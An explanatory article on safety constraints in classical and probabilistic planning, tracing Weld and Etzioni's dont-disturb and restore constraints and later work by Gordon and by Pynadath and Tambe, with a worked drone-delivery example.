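# Safety constraints in automated planning for autonomous agents

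## What does a planner do, and what is a safety constraint?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out a course of action in advance. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Planners organise logistics, configure satellites, and find routes for robots and aircraft.

A safety constraint is a condition that a plan must respect whatever its goal is. A delivery drone may fly to a different customer on each trip, but it must always stay out of closed airspace and away from other aircraft. Researchers have tried to write such conditions into planners since at least 1994, when Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed constraints including dont-disturb, which forbids any action that makes a protected condition false.

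### The planning problem

Symbolic planning describes the world using facts. A state lists the facts that are true at one moment, and any fact not listed counts as false. The simplest version is called STRIPS, after an early planning system. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a STRIPS problem by four parts, ⟨F, I, A, G⟩. F contains every fact that could be true, I contains the facts that are true at the start, A contains the available actions, and G contains the facts that must be true at the end.

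Each action *a* comes with three lists: preconditions Pre(*a*), which must be true before the action can happen, facts that it makes true, Add(*a*), and facts that it makes false, Del(*a*). If the preconditions hold in state *s*, the action leads to the state

$$\delta(s,a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{Del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(a)$$

and every fact on neither list stays as it was. If the preconditions do not hold, the action is unavailable. A plan is a sequence of actions, each available when its turn comes, whose last state contains all of G.

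Suppose a delivery drone is flying over a small town. The planner's map has fifteen square cells, and two cells are adjacent if they share a side. The drone hovers over A2 with a parcel for a customer in E2. The airspace over C2 is closed, and a second drone hovers at C3, inspecting a roof.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | | second drone | | |
| **2** | start | | closed zone | | customer |
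| **1** | | | | | |

The starting state holds facts such as `at(drone, A2)`, `carrying(drone, parcel)` and `adjacent(A2, B2)`. The goal is one fact, `parcel-at(E2)`. Two kinds of action are enough:

- `fly(x, y)` requires that the drone is at x and that x and y are adjacent. It makes `at(drone, y)` true and `at(drone, x)` false.
- `drop(x)` requires that the drone is at x and carries the parcel. It makes `parcel-at(x)` true and `carrying(drone, parcel)` false.

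A simple planner starts from the initial state, applies every available action, and repeats this for each new state until it reaches one that contains the goal. Actions can have costs, and a plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. If every action costs 1, the lowest-cost plan here has five actions: fly to B2, C2, D2 and E2, then drop the parcel. The problem as written allows this plan, even though it takes the drone through the closed zone and within one cell of the second drone.

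Most planning researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. PDDL splits a problem into a domain file, which defines the kinds of facts and actions, and a problem file, which lists the particular objects, starting state and goal (Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance, 2025, *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*). The drone's `fly` and `drop` actions would go in the domain file, since they serve for every delivery, while the closed zone and the customer's address would go in the problem file.

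The action `fly(A2, B2)` leaves out details such as speed, height, wind and how tightly the drone can turn. Trajectory planning accounts for these by searching over continuous motion for a path that the vehicle can physically follow, so a closed zone becomes a volume of space with a boundary in metres. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) illustrates the difference between symbolic actions and physical motion with a door. A symbolic planner has a single action, "open door", but the robot has to identify the type of door, move close to the knob, grasp it, turn it and pull, while monitoring what happens.

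The two kinds of planning can work together. *Combined Task and Motion Planning as Classical AI Planning* (2017) describes a method for a robot arm in which the motion planners and collision checkers run first, and the symbolic planner then searches using their results.

### Adding the constraints

If a rule forbids the drone from ever being in C2, the shortest plan grows from five actions to seven because the drone has to go around. There are eight plans of this length, four going north of C2 and four going south.

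A second rule sets the separation, the minimum distance that two vehicles must keep. The drone may never be in the second drone's cell or in one adjacent to it. This rules out B3, C3 and D3, leaving only the southern routes. One of them runs through B2, B1, C1, D1, D2 and E2, where the drone drops the parcel. Together, the two rules make the route two moves longer.

Formally, the problem now includes a set of constraints, C. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, the last state satisfies the goal, and the whole sequence of states satisfies every constraint in C. Both drone rules are "always" constraints, which require a condition to hold in every state from first to last. In planning languages, any condition on the whole sequence is a trajectory constraint,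 even if the model, like this one, has no continuous motion.

A goal applies only to the last state, so it can express a safety constraint only if the state records past violations. Adding "the drone is not in C2" to the goal would not rule out the five-action plan, which passes through C2 but ends elsewhere. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) records violations with a counter that goes up whenever an action triggers a danger, and the goal requires the counter to end at or below a limit. In the paper, a plan is *feasible* if it reaches the ordinary goal, and *safe* if it also stays within the limit. The limit is zero, so a plan that triggers even one danger is not safe.

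A cost is different again, because a planner can trade it against other costs. Ignoring the second drone, suppose that entering C2 adds a penalty of 1 to the cost of the plan. The direct route then costs 6 and the detour 7, so the lowest-cost plan goes through the closed zone. With a penalty of 3, the direct route costs 8 and the planner takes the detour. But for any finite penalty, the direct route will still cost less if the detour is long enough.

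Preconditions are the hardest to tell apart from safety constraints. In a textbook example from Ghallab and colleagues, harbour robots carry containers between loading docks. A robot can move from one dock to another only if there is a road between them and the destination is unoccupied. The need for a road is a physical limit. The need for an unoccupied dock could also be a physical limit, if there is no room for two robots, or it could be a rule against collisions, and the notation does not record which.

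The difference between a precondition and a constraint on states matters when someone changes the model. A precondition belongs to one action, so if an engineer puts "y is not closed" into `fly` and a colleague later adds an action called `return-to-base`, the colleague has to remember to include the condition there too. A constraint on states covers both actions. *Combined Task and Motion Planning as Classical AI Planning* treats such a constraint as an implicit precondition of every action and distinguishes it from an invariant, a formula that is true in every reachable state anyway. "The drone is in exactly one cell" is an invariant of the example, and it adds no safety because it rules out no plans.

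The constraints so far have all been hard. *U-Define* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, gives the usual distinction: violating a hard constraint makes a solution unacceptable, while a soft constraint expresses a preference, and violating it only makes the solution worse. Suppose there is a school playground under C1. If "never fly over the playground" is hard, column C is completely blocked and the drone has no valid plan. If it is soft, with a penalty of 2, the southern plan is still valid and now costs 9. Whoever labels a rule hard is therefore deciding that making no delivery is better than breaking the rule.

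### Where a constraint can act

The same rule about C2 can take effect at four places between the writing of the problem and the landing of the drone.

A safety constraint can be applied as early as the **problem description**, before any search. The crudest way is to delete C2 from the map. A more general way is compilation, in which a program rewrites a planning problem with constraints as an ordinary one that existing planners can solve. The compilers of Mantenoglou and colleagues handle an "always" rule by adding a precondition to each action, which requires the rule's condition to still be true after the action. The condition would be false after `fly(B2, C2)`, so the planner can't choose that action.

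A planner can instead keep the constraints separate and test them during the search, discarding any branch that breaks one. *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (2023) takes this approach for robots whose actions can have several outcomes. The planner applies the safety rule to every possible next state and accepts an action only if all of those states satisfy it. If the robot is already in an unsafe state, the planner looks for the fastest or most efficient way to restore safety.

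The third place to test constraints is the **finished plan**. A separate program works out each state in turn and tests the constraints. Such validators exist for PDDL. Banihashemi and colleagues used one called VAL, together with human experts, to check planning models written by the language model GPT-4o. This kind of check doesn't depend on how the plan was produced, so it is useful when the plan comes from a language model or from a person working quickly. Its weakness is that if it rejects the plan, the drone has no plan to follow until somebody produces another.

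The last stage is **execution**. A gust can push the drone into C2 even if the plan avoids it. A runtime monitor is a component that checks the agent's actions as they happen and can block or replace them. Ordinary plan execution does much less. Run-Plan, a basic procedure from Ghallab and colleagues, observes the current state before each action and stops with a failure if the action is not applicable, but it checks nothing else. If the closed-zone rule existed only inside the planner's search, Run-Plan could not enforce it during flight.

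In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) divide safety more coarsely, into planning-time, policy-time and execution-time safety. Policy-time safety covers systems in which a policy, a rule that picks the next action from the current situation, proposes actions and a safety method shapes them before the robot commits to them. They found limited evidence for these methods. They also warn that improving safety in one layer does not guarantee the safety of the complete system. The drone example supports this, because even a perfect search would not protect the drone from the gust.

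### What classical planning assumes

The planning problem defined above is a *classical* one, and it rests on assumptions that are easy to miss in a small example. Ghallab and colleagues list four:

- The world is finite and static. It changes only when the agent acts, which excludes other agents and outside events.
- Actions are deterministic, so the agent can predict the result of each one with certainty.
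- The agent always has complete information about the current state.
- There is no explicit time, and no two actions happen at once. A plan has an order but no clock.

According to the textbook, few if any real environments meet all four assumptions. These assumptions remain in use because they keep problems small. The drone example has 240 possible states: 15 with the parcel on board and 225 combinations of drone and parcel positions after the drop. If the second drone can also be in any cell, the number rises to 3,600.

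Nau (2025) accepts the resulting errors in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, his lecture slides for the book, provided that they are infrequent and do not have severe consequences. In his examples, a service robot's gripper slips on the doorknob, a navigation error takes the robot to the wrong room, or someone puts an object on top of it. A robot in the wrong room can try again, but aircraft cannot recover from a collision, so in shared airspace the second condition fails even if errors are infrequent.

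A shared space most directly breaks the assumption that the world is static. Suppose that while the first drone is flying the southern route, the second finishes with the roof and flies from C3 to D3 and then D2. By then the first drone has made three moves and is at C1. Its next planned action is `fly(C1, D1)`. The preconditions still hold, because the drone is at C1 and D1 is adjacent, so Run-Plan executes the action. The two drones end up in adjacent cells and have lost separation.

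The search was correct. The plan satisfied both constraints in the model, where the second drone stayed at C3 throughout because none of the first drone's actions could move it.

The other assumptions can fail too. The first drone may not have detected the second one, or may have the wrong position for it. Wind makes the effect of `fly` uncertain, so a planner that accounts for wind may only be able to enforce a chance constraint, which limits the probability that the plan violates a rule. And without an explicit representation of time, the plan cannot include the obvious remedy of waiting at C1 until the other drone has gone.

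Some researchers only partly relax the assumption that the world is static. Klassen and colleagues give each agent in a shared environment its own set of actions, but in their simplified setting the other agents act only after the first has finished its plan. That suits their example of roommates who cook in the same kitchen one after another. Drones over a town, however, fly at the same time, so each drone's planner needs either a forecast of where the others will be or an agreement about which drone flies where.

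## How did Asimov's First Law become a planning constraint?

Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer, gave his fictional robots three laws in the 1942 short story "Runaround". Lightly reworded, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, nor may it allow one to come to harm through inaction.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except where an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

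By the early 1990s, computing researchers were discussing Asimov's laws as a practical matter. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) considered their implications for information technology. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) turned part of the First Law into constraints that a planner can check while it builds a plan.

At the University of Washington, Etzioni and Weld were developing the Internet Softbot, a "software robot" that ran UNIX commands for its user. The user made a request, such as sending the budget memos to a colleague, and a planner worked out which commands to run. The planner was sound, meaning that every plan it produced would reach the goal if its model of the world was right. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) explains that soundness is not enough, because a goal usually has many plans with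 different side effects. If the user asks the softbot to bring disk use below 90%, it can succeed by deleting irreplaceable documents.

*The First Law of Robotics* adds a physical example. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed, then leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. From such cases Weld and Etzioni drew four questions:

- How should one formalise "harm"?
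- How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computation?
- What should an agent do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm?
- When should an agent stop people from harming themselves?

They answered the first three questions with two constraints, dont-disturb and restore, and a fixed order of priority. They only sketched an answer to the fourth. They wanted to show what technical problems the First Law raises and to persuade other researchers to work on them, and did not claim to have found the right formalisation.

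### Three approaches they rejected

Weld and Etzioni preferred to represent harm with constraints rather than a utility function, which ranks states of the world from better to worse, because a utility function makes the search harder. A planner that uses one has to find the best plan, and in the worst case it must examine every plan to do so. With constraints, it can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal and respects them. Weld and Etzioni conceded that constraints express less. If every way of freeing disk space destroys something, a constraint against losing files rules out all the plans, while a utility function can still pick out the one with the smallest loss.

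General temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what is true at which times, can express many more kinds of harm than dont-disturb can. An agent using it would have to prove that each action was harmless before executing it. Weld and Etzioni called this approach elegant but computationally intractable. They judged ILP and ZENO, two existing planners that accepted goals with conditions over time, too inefficient for their needs.

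The remaining option was a reactive agent, which does no planning and responds to each situation with ready-made behaviour. An engineer could try to make all of that behaviour safe by hand, but would have to repeat the work for every goal, and a general-purpose assistant has many goals. Users also disagree about what counts as harm, so the engineer might have to rebuild the agent for each new user. With a planner that takes constraints, the engineer only has to change the list of constraints.

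### Two constraints and their order of priority

Weld and Etzioni keep the assumptions of classical planning, but unlike STRIPS actions, their actions can have conditional effects, which happen only if some other fact is true when the agent acts. Their model has no general rules for deriving one fact from another, so the description of each action must list every fact that the action changes. Safety therefore depends on the descriptions, because if an engineer forgets to list an effect, the planner cannot check it against the safety constraints.

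A dont-disturb constraint takes one logical sentence and forbids the agent to make it false. This is the constraint for the softbot:

`dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

The symbol ∨ means "or", and f can be any file, so the sentence is true when every file has a copy on tape or still exists on disk. Deleting a file makes the sentence false only if the file has no copy on tape.

For the formal definition, let W₀ describe the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the j-th action. Let C be the protected sentence, and let θ be a substitution, which puts a particular object, such as `paper.tex`, in place of each variable. A sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every substitution θ and every j from 1 to n,

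$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta$$

where ⊨ means that the sentence on the right follows from the description on the left. In words, whatever instance of C was true at the start must be true after every action. If a plan leaves the order of some actions open, every possible order has to pass.

Dont-disturb differs from the "always" constraints in the delivery example because of its opening "if". The "always" constraints also cover the first state. Weld and Etzioni illustrate the difference with a user called Gore, whose files should all be protected from other readers. If his `.plan` file is already readable when the agent starts, an "always" constraint has failed before the first action, and no plan can satisfy it. Dont-disturb only requires the agent to avoid making any of his other files readable, so it can leave `.plan` as it is.

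This wording also makes every set of dont-disturb constraints mutually consistent. Each constraint protects only what is already true, so an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. With ordinary behavioural constraints, a user can demand two things that cannot both be true. No general procedure can detect every such conflict, because that would require deciding whether an arbitrary sentence of first-order logic can be true.

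Weld and Etzioni even allow dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". They read it as an order not to change the truth value of any instance of P. That reading works if the two halves count as separate constraints, one protecting the instances that are true and the other those that are false. If P(x) ∧ ¬P(x) is a single sentence, it is a contradiction and never true at the start, so the definition would forbid nothing. A consistent set of constraints can also stop the agent from doing anything, as happens when a user protects every fact in the model.

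For many conditions dont-disturb is too strict. A softbot that searches old mail has to uncompress the files first, and the user only wants them compressed again afterwards. The weaker constraint for this is `restore(compressed(f))`. With Wₙ as the final state and G as the goal, a plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every substitution θ,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } (W_n \models C\theta \text{ or } G \models \neg C\theta)$$

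A restore constraint applies only to the final state, and the goal can cancel it. Like a dont-disturb constraint, it is measured against the initial state, so the agent does not have to clean up after anyone else. In the paper's vocabulary, an agent is *safe* if it respects all its dont-disturb constraints and *tidy* if it respects all its restore constraints.

The order of priority is dont-disturb, then the goal, then restore. If the softbot can free disk space only by deleting valuable files that have no backup, it should refuse the request. If it can carry out a command only by leaving one file uncompressed, it should go ahead. Ranking dont-disturb above the goal follows Asimov, who put preventing harm to humans above obedience. His Third Law, on the robot's own survival, has no counterpart in the paper.

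### Checking a new action

The planner in the delivery example searched forward from the initial state, but Weld and Etzioni had in mind planners such as UCPOP, which work by adding to an incomplete plan. UCPOP adds an action that achieves a goal, then treats that action's preconditions as new goals. Before it accepts an action, it checks for threats, which are effects that could undo something another action relies on. Weld and Etzioni extended this check to cover safety constraints.

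The extension is a function called *violation*. It takes an effect of the new action and a constraint, and returns the conditions under which the effect would make the constraint false. If the effect is ¬P and the constraint protects P ∨ Q, the result is ¬Q, because making P false violates the constraint only when Q is also false. A result of "true" means the effect always violates the constraint, and "false" means it never does.

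Suppose the softbot needs disk space and the planner considers the UNIX command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes a document and has the effect ¬isa(paper.tex, file). The planner compares this effect with the tape constraint and gets ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), which means the deletion is harmful if the document has no copy on tape. Because the result is not "false", the planner must use one of four repairs before continuing.

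| Repair | When it is possible | What the planner does | For `rm paper.tex` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true in the initial state | Adds the action unchanged | Impossible, because the document exists at the start |
| Confront | The effect happens only under some condition S | Adds a subgoal that S be false when the action happens | Impossible, because `rm` deletes unconditionally |
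| Evade | The harm depends on some further condition R | Ensures that R is false after the action | Possible, by copying the document to tape |
| Refuse | Always | Drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal | Possible |

To evade, the planner needs `written.to.tape(paper.tex)` to be true after the deletion. It uses goal regression, working backwards through `rm` to find what must be true beforehand. Deleting the file from the disk does not change what is on the tape, so the copy must exist before the deletion. The planner makes this a new subgoal and adds a command that writes the file to tape. To refuse, it would instead drop `rm paper.tex` and perhaps delete a file that already has a backup.

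Confrontation applies only to actions with conditional effects. Suppose a clean-up command deletes a file only if the file is in the temporary folder, and `paper.tex` is there. The planner can still use the command if it first moves `paper.tex` to another folder, which prevents the harmful effect. With evasion, the planner instead lets the effect happen but makes it harmless.

The closed airspace in the delivery example leaves the planner fewer options than the softbot's constraint, where the "or" gives it a chance to repair a dangerous action. Written as a dont-disturb constraint, the airspace rule protects a single fact, that the drone is not in C2. That fact is true at the start, and the action `fly(B2, C2)` makes it false unconditionally. No second condition could make the entry harmless, so the planner has to reject the action and find a route around C2.

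The test is conservative when an action is not fully specified. For example, UCPOP can add "delete some file" to a plan and choose the file later. For such an action, *violation* may overestimate the danger. The plans that pass are still safe, but the planner may reject the only safe plan and find nothing. Weld and Etzioni believed that removing this weakness would make the test take exponential time in the worst case.

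### Tidying up in two phases

The planner handles restore constraints in two phases. It first plans for the user's goal, respecting dont-disturb constraints but ignoring restore constraints. It then uses *violation* to compare the effects of each action in the finished plan with each restore constraint. If an effect undoes a condition, the planner adds a goal to restore it, but only if the condition was true at the start. An effect that covers many objects, such as uncompressing a whole folder, produces one clean-up goal for each object whose condition was true.

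The planner then extends the plan to meet these goals. If it can't find a way to meet one, it abandons that goal and moves on to the next, so obedience takes priority over tidiness. Each clean-up action goes through the same check because it can make a new mess. In Weld and Etzioni's kitchen example, wiping the counter drops crumbs on a clean floor. The planner can then add a step to sweep the floor or prevent the mess by catching the crumbs as they fall.

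The method fails when the first phase commits the agent to the wrong action. Suppose the softbot must send a colleague a plain-text version of a formatted document, and a restore constraint protects the formatting. It can strip the formatting from the original, which no command can reverse, or it can make a copy and strip that. The first phase ignores restore constraints, so it accepts either option. If the planner chooses to strip the original, the second phase cannot restore the formatting, even though making a copy would have satisfied the constraint. The planner could reconsider its first-phase choices whenever the second phase fails, but Weld and Etzioni warn that this could lead to a search through every way of reaching the goal.

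They report that the problem did not arise in the cases they investigated, such as searching compressed mail files. One reason they give is that most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible. For example, `compress` undoes `uncompress`, and a few steps will clean up most spills. They also conjecture that clean-up goals rarely interfere with each other, so a planner can handle them in any order without undoing earlier work.

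Outside those settings, being able to reverse an action is a weaker reason to allow it. A drone that enters closed airspace can leave again, but it cannot undo having been there, so a restore constraint cannot enforce that rule. Whoever writes the constraints has to know which kinds of damage the agent can repair, and use dont-disturb for the kinds it cannot.

### What the checks cost

One call to *violation* takes time proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of facts in the action's effects and *c* is the number of facts in the constraint after conversion to a standard form, a series of "or" clauses joined by "and". Checking an action with four effects against a constraint with five facts takes about 20 comparisons. With fifty such constraints, the planner makes about 1,000 comparisons each time it adds an action, which is very little work for a computer. The conversion can make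 a complicated constraint much longer, but simple ones like the tape constraint are already in standard form.

The repairs also take little time to apply. Refusing takes constant time, disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state, and confronting takes time proportional to the size of the condition S. Evading takes as long as working backwards through the action.

It is much harder to say how the constraints change the number of plans the planner has to consider. Each refusal removes an option, which can speed up the search. But it can also remove the short solutions and force the planner to look for longer ones, and on some problems the planner may never stop. Confrontation and evasion leave the number of options unchanged but can add new subgoals. Weld and Etzioni's claim that harm can be detected in polynomial time therefore applies to the check on each action, and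 finding a safe plan can still take far longer.

Clean-up goals also add planning work, which grows in proportion to the number of those goals if the messy actions are easy to reverse and the goals don't interfere with each other. If a clean-up goal is impossible, the planner may search forever instead of dropping it.

All of this is analysis without experiments. In their July 1994 softbot article, Etzioni and Weld called the safety ideas preliminary and "as yet unimplemented", so their remark that tidying worked in the cases they investigated carries less weight than a test on a running planner would.

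### Hard cases for the definitions

Weld and Etzioni explain dont-disturb in words as a ban on any action that makes C false. Their formula is weaker, because it protects only what was true in the initial state. Suppose the delivery drone begins its flight inside C2, perhaps because the authorities closed the zone while it was there. "The drone is not in C2" is false in W₀, so under the formula the drone may leave the zone and then fly straight back through it. Under the ban as worded, the drone could stay or leave, but could not return.

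The exemption is narrow because the formula applies to each substitution separately. A drone that starts too close to one aircraft must still keep its distance from all the others. But if separation is a single true-or-false condition for each pair, the drone may fly even closer to the first aircraft, since that condition is already false.

A file that the softbot creates during the plan raises the same difficulty. If the softbot runs a program that writes its measurements to `results.dat`, and then deletes `results.dat` to save space, the formula does not protect the file, because it was neither on disk nor on tape at the start. Disavow leads to the same answer, because "results.dat is not a file" was true in the initial state. This is the right outcome for a scratch file, but losing measurements that nobody can repeat is exactly the kind of harm that the constraint should prevent. The definition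 treats both cases alike because it depends on when the file appeared and not on what it contains. A document that the user saves while the plan is running is also unprotected, although the model excludes this case by assuming a static world.

Disavow can also let through a plan that the formula forbids. Suppose that the only copy of `thesis.tex` is on tape. The user asks the softbot to print the thesis, free the tape for reuse and keep disk use below 90%. The planner considers a plan with four steps:

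1. Copy the thesis from tape to disk.
2. Print it.
3. Erase the tape.
4. Delete the copy on disk.

Erasing the tape passes by evasion, because the thesis is on disk at that moment. Deleting the disk copy then passes by disavowal, because "thesis.tex is not a file on disk" was true in the initial state. Both copies are now gone, even though the protected sentence was true at the start because the thesis was on tape. The planner would avoid this mistake if it checked whether the whole protected sentence was false at the start, not just whether the effect was already true. The two checks give the same result for constraints on a single fact, so the error appears only when a constraint contains an "or".

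The formula for restore has a different kind of gap. It allows a mess only if the goal logically requires it, as when the user asks for an uncompressed file. If the user instead asks for a printout, the softbot may uncompress the file to print it and then find the disk too full to compress it again. The plan fails the formula because the goal does not require the file to stay uncompressed. The algorithm drops the clean-up goal and prints the file anyway, so an agent can follow the order of priority correctly and still not count as tidy.

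### What Weld and Etzioni left unsolved

An agent can do harm by using up resources such as fuel, paper or money. It cannot put them back afterwards, and a ban on consuming them would be too strict because a plan may have a good reason to do so. Weld and Etzioni suggest a third constraint, min-consume, which would require a *thrifty* agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible. The planner may have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least, which is the same problem that led Weld and Etzioni to reject utility functions.

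Weld and Etzioni made even less progress on the second half of the First Law, harm through inaction. They call an agent *vigilant* if it prevents people from harming themselves, and they see a primitive form of this in programs that ask for confirmation before deleting all of a user's files. They propose giving each constraint an extra argument that specifies whose behaviour it covers. With `self`, the constraints work as before. With `Sam`, the agent would clean up after Sam and try to stop him from violating dont-disturb constraints. With `everyone`, it would do this for all other agents.

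They raise three objections to this idea. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to achieve, so it might tidy away something that Sam wants left out, or start cleaning while he is still working. They also expect that people would find a vigilant agent extremely annoying. And in a complex world that the agent can only partly observe, there could always be some danger it hasn't noticed, so it might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for hazards. The paper's constraints avoid this last problem because they apply only to the agent's own actions, but this also means that an agent can satisfy all of them without trying to prevent an accident it sees happening.

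Weld and Etzioni end by asking whether constraints like dont-disturb and restore are the right way to represent harm at all, and how the safety of agents relates to the established field of software safety. They also ask whether an agent can weigh one harm against another without the heavy computation of decision theory, and what guarantees it could give about its use of resources. Weld returned to the question of what counts as harm in a lecture at Cornell University, which the university reported in *Be Careful What You Tell Your Robot to Do, Expert Warns* (2017). His example was a cooking robot, which needs to know whether the person it cooks for has a deadly peanut allergy. A rule about protecting facts won't help that robot if the allergy is missing from its model.

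The question they rank as most important is how to drop the assumptions that the world is static and that the agent has complete information. Their group had already made progress on dropping the assumption of complete information. *The XII Planner* (Weld, Golden and Etzioni) describes a working planner that allows for gaps in its information and alternates between planning and acting so that it can gather what it needs. It still assumes that the information it has is correct. The Internet Softbot used this planner by May 1995, when Etzioni and Weld (1995) surveyed the field in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* and still listed safety systems for softbots among the most pressing research challenges.

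## What did later researchers take from the First Law work?

Weld and Etzioni had asked other researchers to work on the problem. Gordon (2000) responded in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, which dealt with agents that learn. Pynadath and Tambe (2001) responded in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, which dealt with agents that work alongside people and cited both earlier papers.

Both replies kept the aim but changed the method. Weld and Etzioni had set aside general temporal logic and utility functions because these make planning too slow. Gordon wrote her constraints in temporal logic, and Pynadath and Tambe added theirs to agents that maximise a form of utility. Other researchers criticised Asimov's own laws or used them as a test case. Their work resembles the 1994 paper in places, but that alone is not evidence that the paper influenced them.

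### Rechecking a plan that learns

Diana Gordon, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, considered the First Law too general to build into a machine directly. Someone first has to turn it into properties that a program can test, such as "Never delete a user's file." She was concerned about agents that pass these tests and then change their plans by learning. She called an agent "Asimovian" if it can check, reasonably quickly, that the properties still hold after each change.

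Her plans are finite-state machines. Each state is a stage in the agent's task, such as collecting samples, rather than a description of the world. Each transition between states has a condition that specifies which actions trigger it. Such a plan can run indefinitely, while a classical plan ends when it reaches the goal.

In Gordon's example, a far rover on another planet collects samples and delivers them to an intermediary rover. The intermediary takes them to a lander, which sends data to Earth. The designers want two properties, where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually":

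- The intermediary never delivers while the lander is transmitting: □¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit).
- If the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives: □(F-deliver → ◇L-receive).

The "never" property works like the rule that keeps the delivery drone out of C2, except that it forbids a combination of actions. The "eventually" property requires an agent to act. Dont-disturb cannot express a duty to act, although the First Law's clause about inaction requires one.

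Gordon tests both with model checking, which searches everything the agents' joint plan allows and either confirms the property or finds a counterexample. A joint state combines one state from each agent's plan, so three agents with 45 states each have 45³ = 91,125 joint states. Each additional agent multiplies the number again, which makes a full search after every change impractical.

If learning deletes a transition or narrows its condition, no search is needed, because the new plan allows only action sequences that the old plan already allowed, and all of those had the property. A lander with a damaged transmitter can therefore drop the action "transmit" without rechecking anything. A plan that allows no action sequences also has the property but is useless, so the learner has to rule that out separately.

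| Change to the plan | "Never" property | "Eventually" property |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or narrow its condition | Safe | Safe |
| Move a condition to another existing transition from the same state, or make the agent stay in that state | Safe if there is a single plan | Recheck |
| Add a transition or widen its condition | Recheck | Recheck |

A rover that stays in its current state performs no newly forbidden action, but it may stay there forever and never make the delivery that another agent is waiting for. When agents keep separate plans instead of a single plan, as they often do, changing one agent's plan can allow a joint transition that did not exist before, so only deleting and narrowing remain safe without a recheck.

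For the riskier changes Gordon wrote checks that examine only what the change could affect. She timed them on randomly generated plans for three agents, with 30 runs for each method. These are the average times with 45 states per agent, leaving out the time needed to rebuild the joint plan:

| Change | Property | Full check | Faster check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect any transition | "Never" | 0.21 seconds | 0.0005 seconds |
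| Redirect any transition | "Eventually" | 0.18 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Widen a condition | "Never" | 0.21 seconds | 0.000002 seconds |
| Widen a condition | "Eventually" | 2,870 seconds | 0.000006 seconds |

The bottom row shows the half-billion-fold speed-up that Gordon reports. In that row, the full check found more than 12,000 errors per run on average and started a further search for each one, while the faster check only looks at the newly allowed actions and then accepts or rejects the change. The faster check never accepts a change that breaks the property, but half of its verdicts at this size were false alarms. Gordon argues that the agent can try a long series of other changes in the time one full check would take. For the general case in the second row, the speed-up was only a factor of two.

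Her method does not handle probabilities or deadlines, and an assistant that has to guess whether its user will turn up to a meeting needs both. The method treats each transition as either possible or impossible, and "eventually" sets no time limit.

### Adding constraints to an agent that weighs costs

Pynadath and Tambe worked on such assistants at the University of Southern California. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system that helped their research group with everyday tasks. Each user had a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order meals and volunteer its user to give a talk. Friday often had to choose between making a decision itself and asking the user, who might be busy or out of reach. An early version made this choice once and then stuck to it, and the researchers reported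 that it failed dramatically.

They replaced it with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of planning in which actions have uncertain results. An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a), which is negative for a cost. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. Because the agent cannot know which states it will pass through, the solution is a policy, which gives an action for every state. The best policy picks the action that achieves the maximum in

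$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Standard algorithms start with a guess for every V(s) and apply the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

Suppose a meeting starts in ten minutes and the user is not in the building. With invented rewards, and γ set to 1, Friday has three options:

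- **Cancel.** There is an 80% chance that the user was not coming, which is worth 5 because nobody waits for nothing. There is a 20% chance that the user was on the way, which costs 10. The expected value is 4 − 2 = 2.
- **Ask and wait.** Asking costs 1. There is a 50% chance of a reply in time, worth 5, and a 50% chance that everyone waits in vain, which costs 4. The expected value is −1 + 2.5 − 2 = −0.5.
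- **Postpone, then ask.** Postponing costs another 1, but the extra time raises the chance of a reply to 80%. The expected value is −2 + 4 − 0.8 = 1.2.

Friday cancels unless the user has ruled that it must never cancel without asking. In that case, the maximum is over only the other two options, so Friday postpones the meeting and then asks. The rule also lowers the value of this state from 2 to 1.2, so an hour earlier it may be better to contact the user straight away.

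Pynadath and Tambe defined four types of constraint, which forbid or require behaviour. They changed the standard MDP algorithms to produce policies that obey these constraints, and proved the new algorithm correct. Forbidding an outcome is harder than forbidding an action, because an absolute ban on an outcome also excludes any action with even a small chance of leading to it. If a gust could blow the delivery drone from B2 into C2, a ban on C2 would also rule out visiting B2. A requirement can cover only what the agent controls, so Friday can be required to send a question but not to get an answer.

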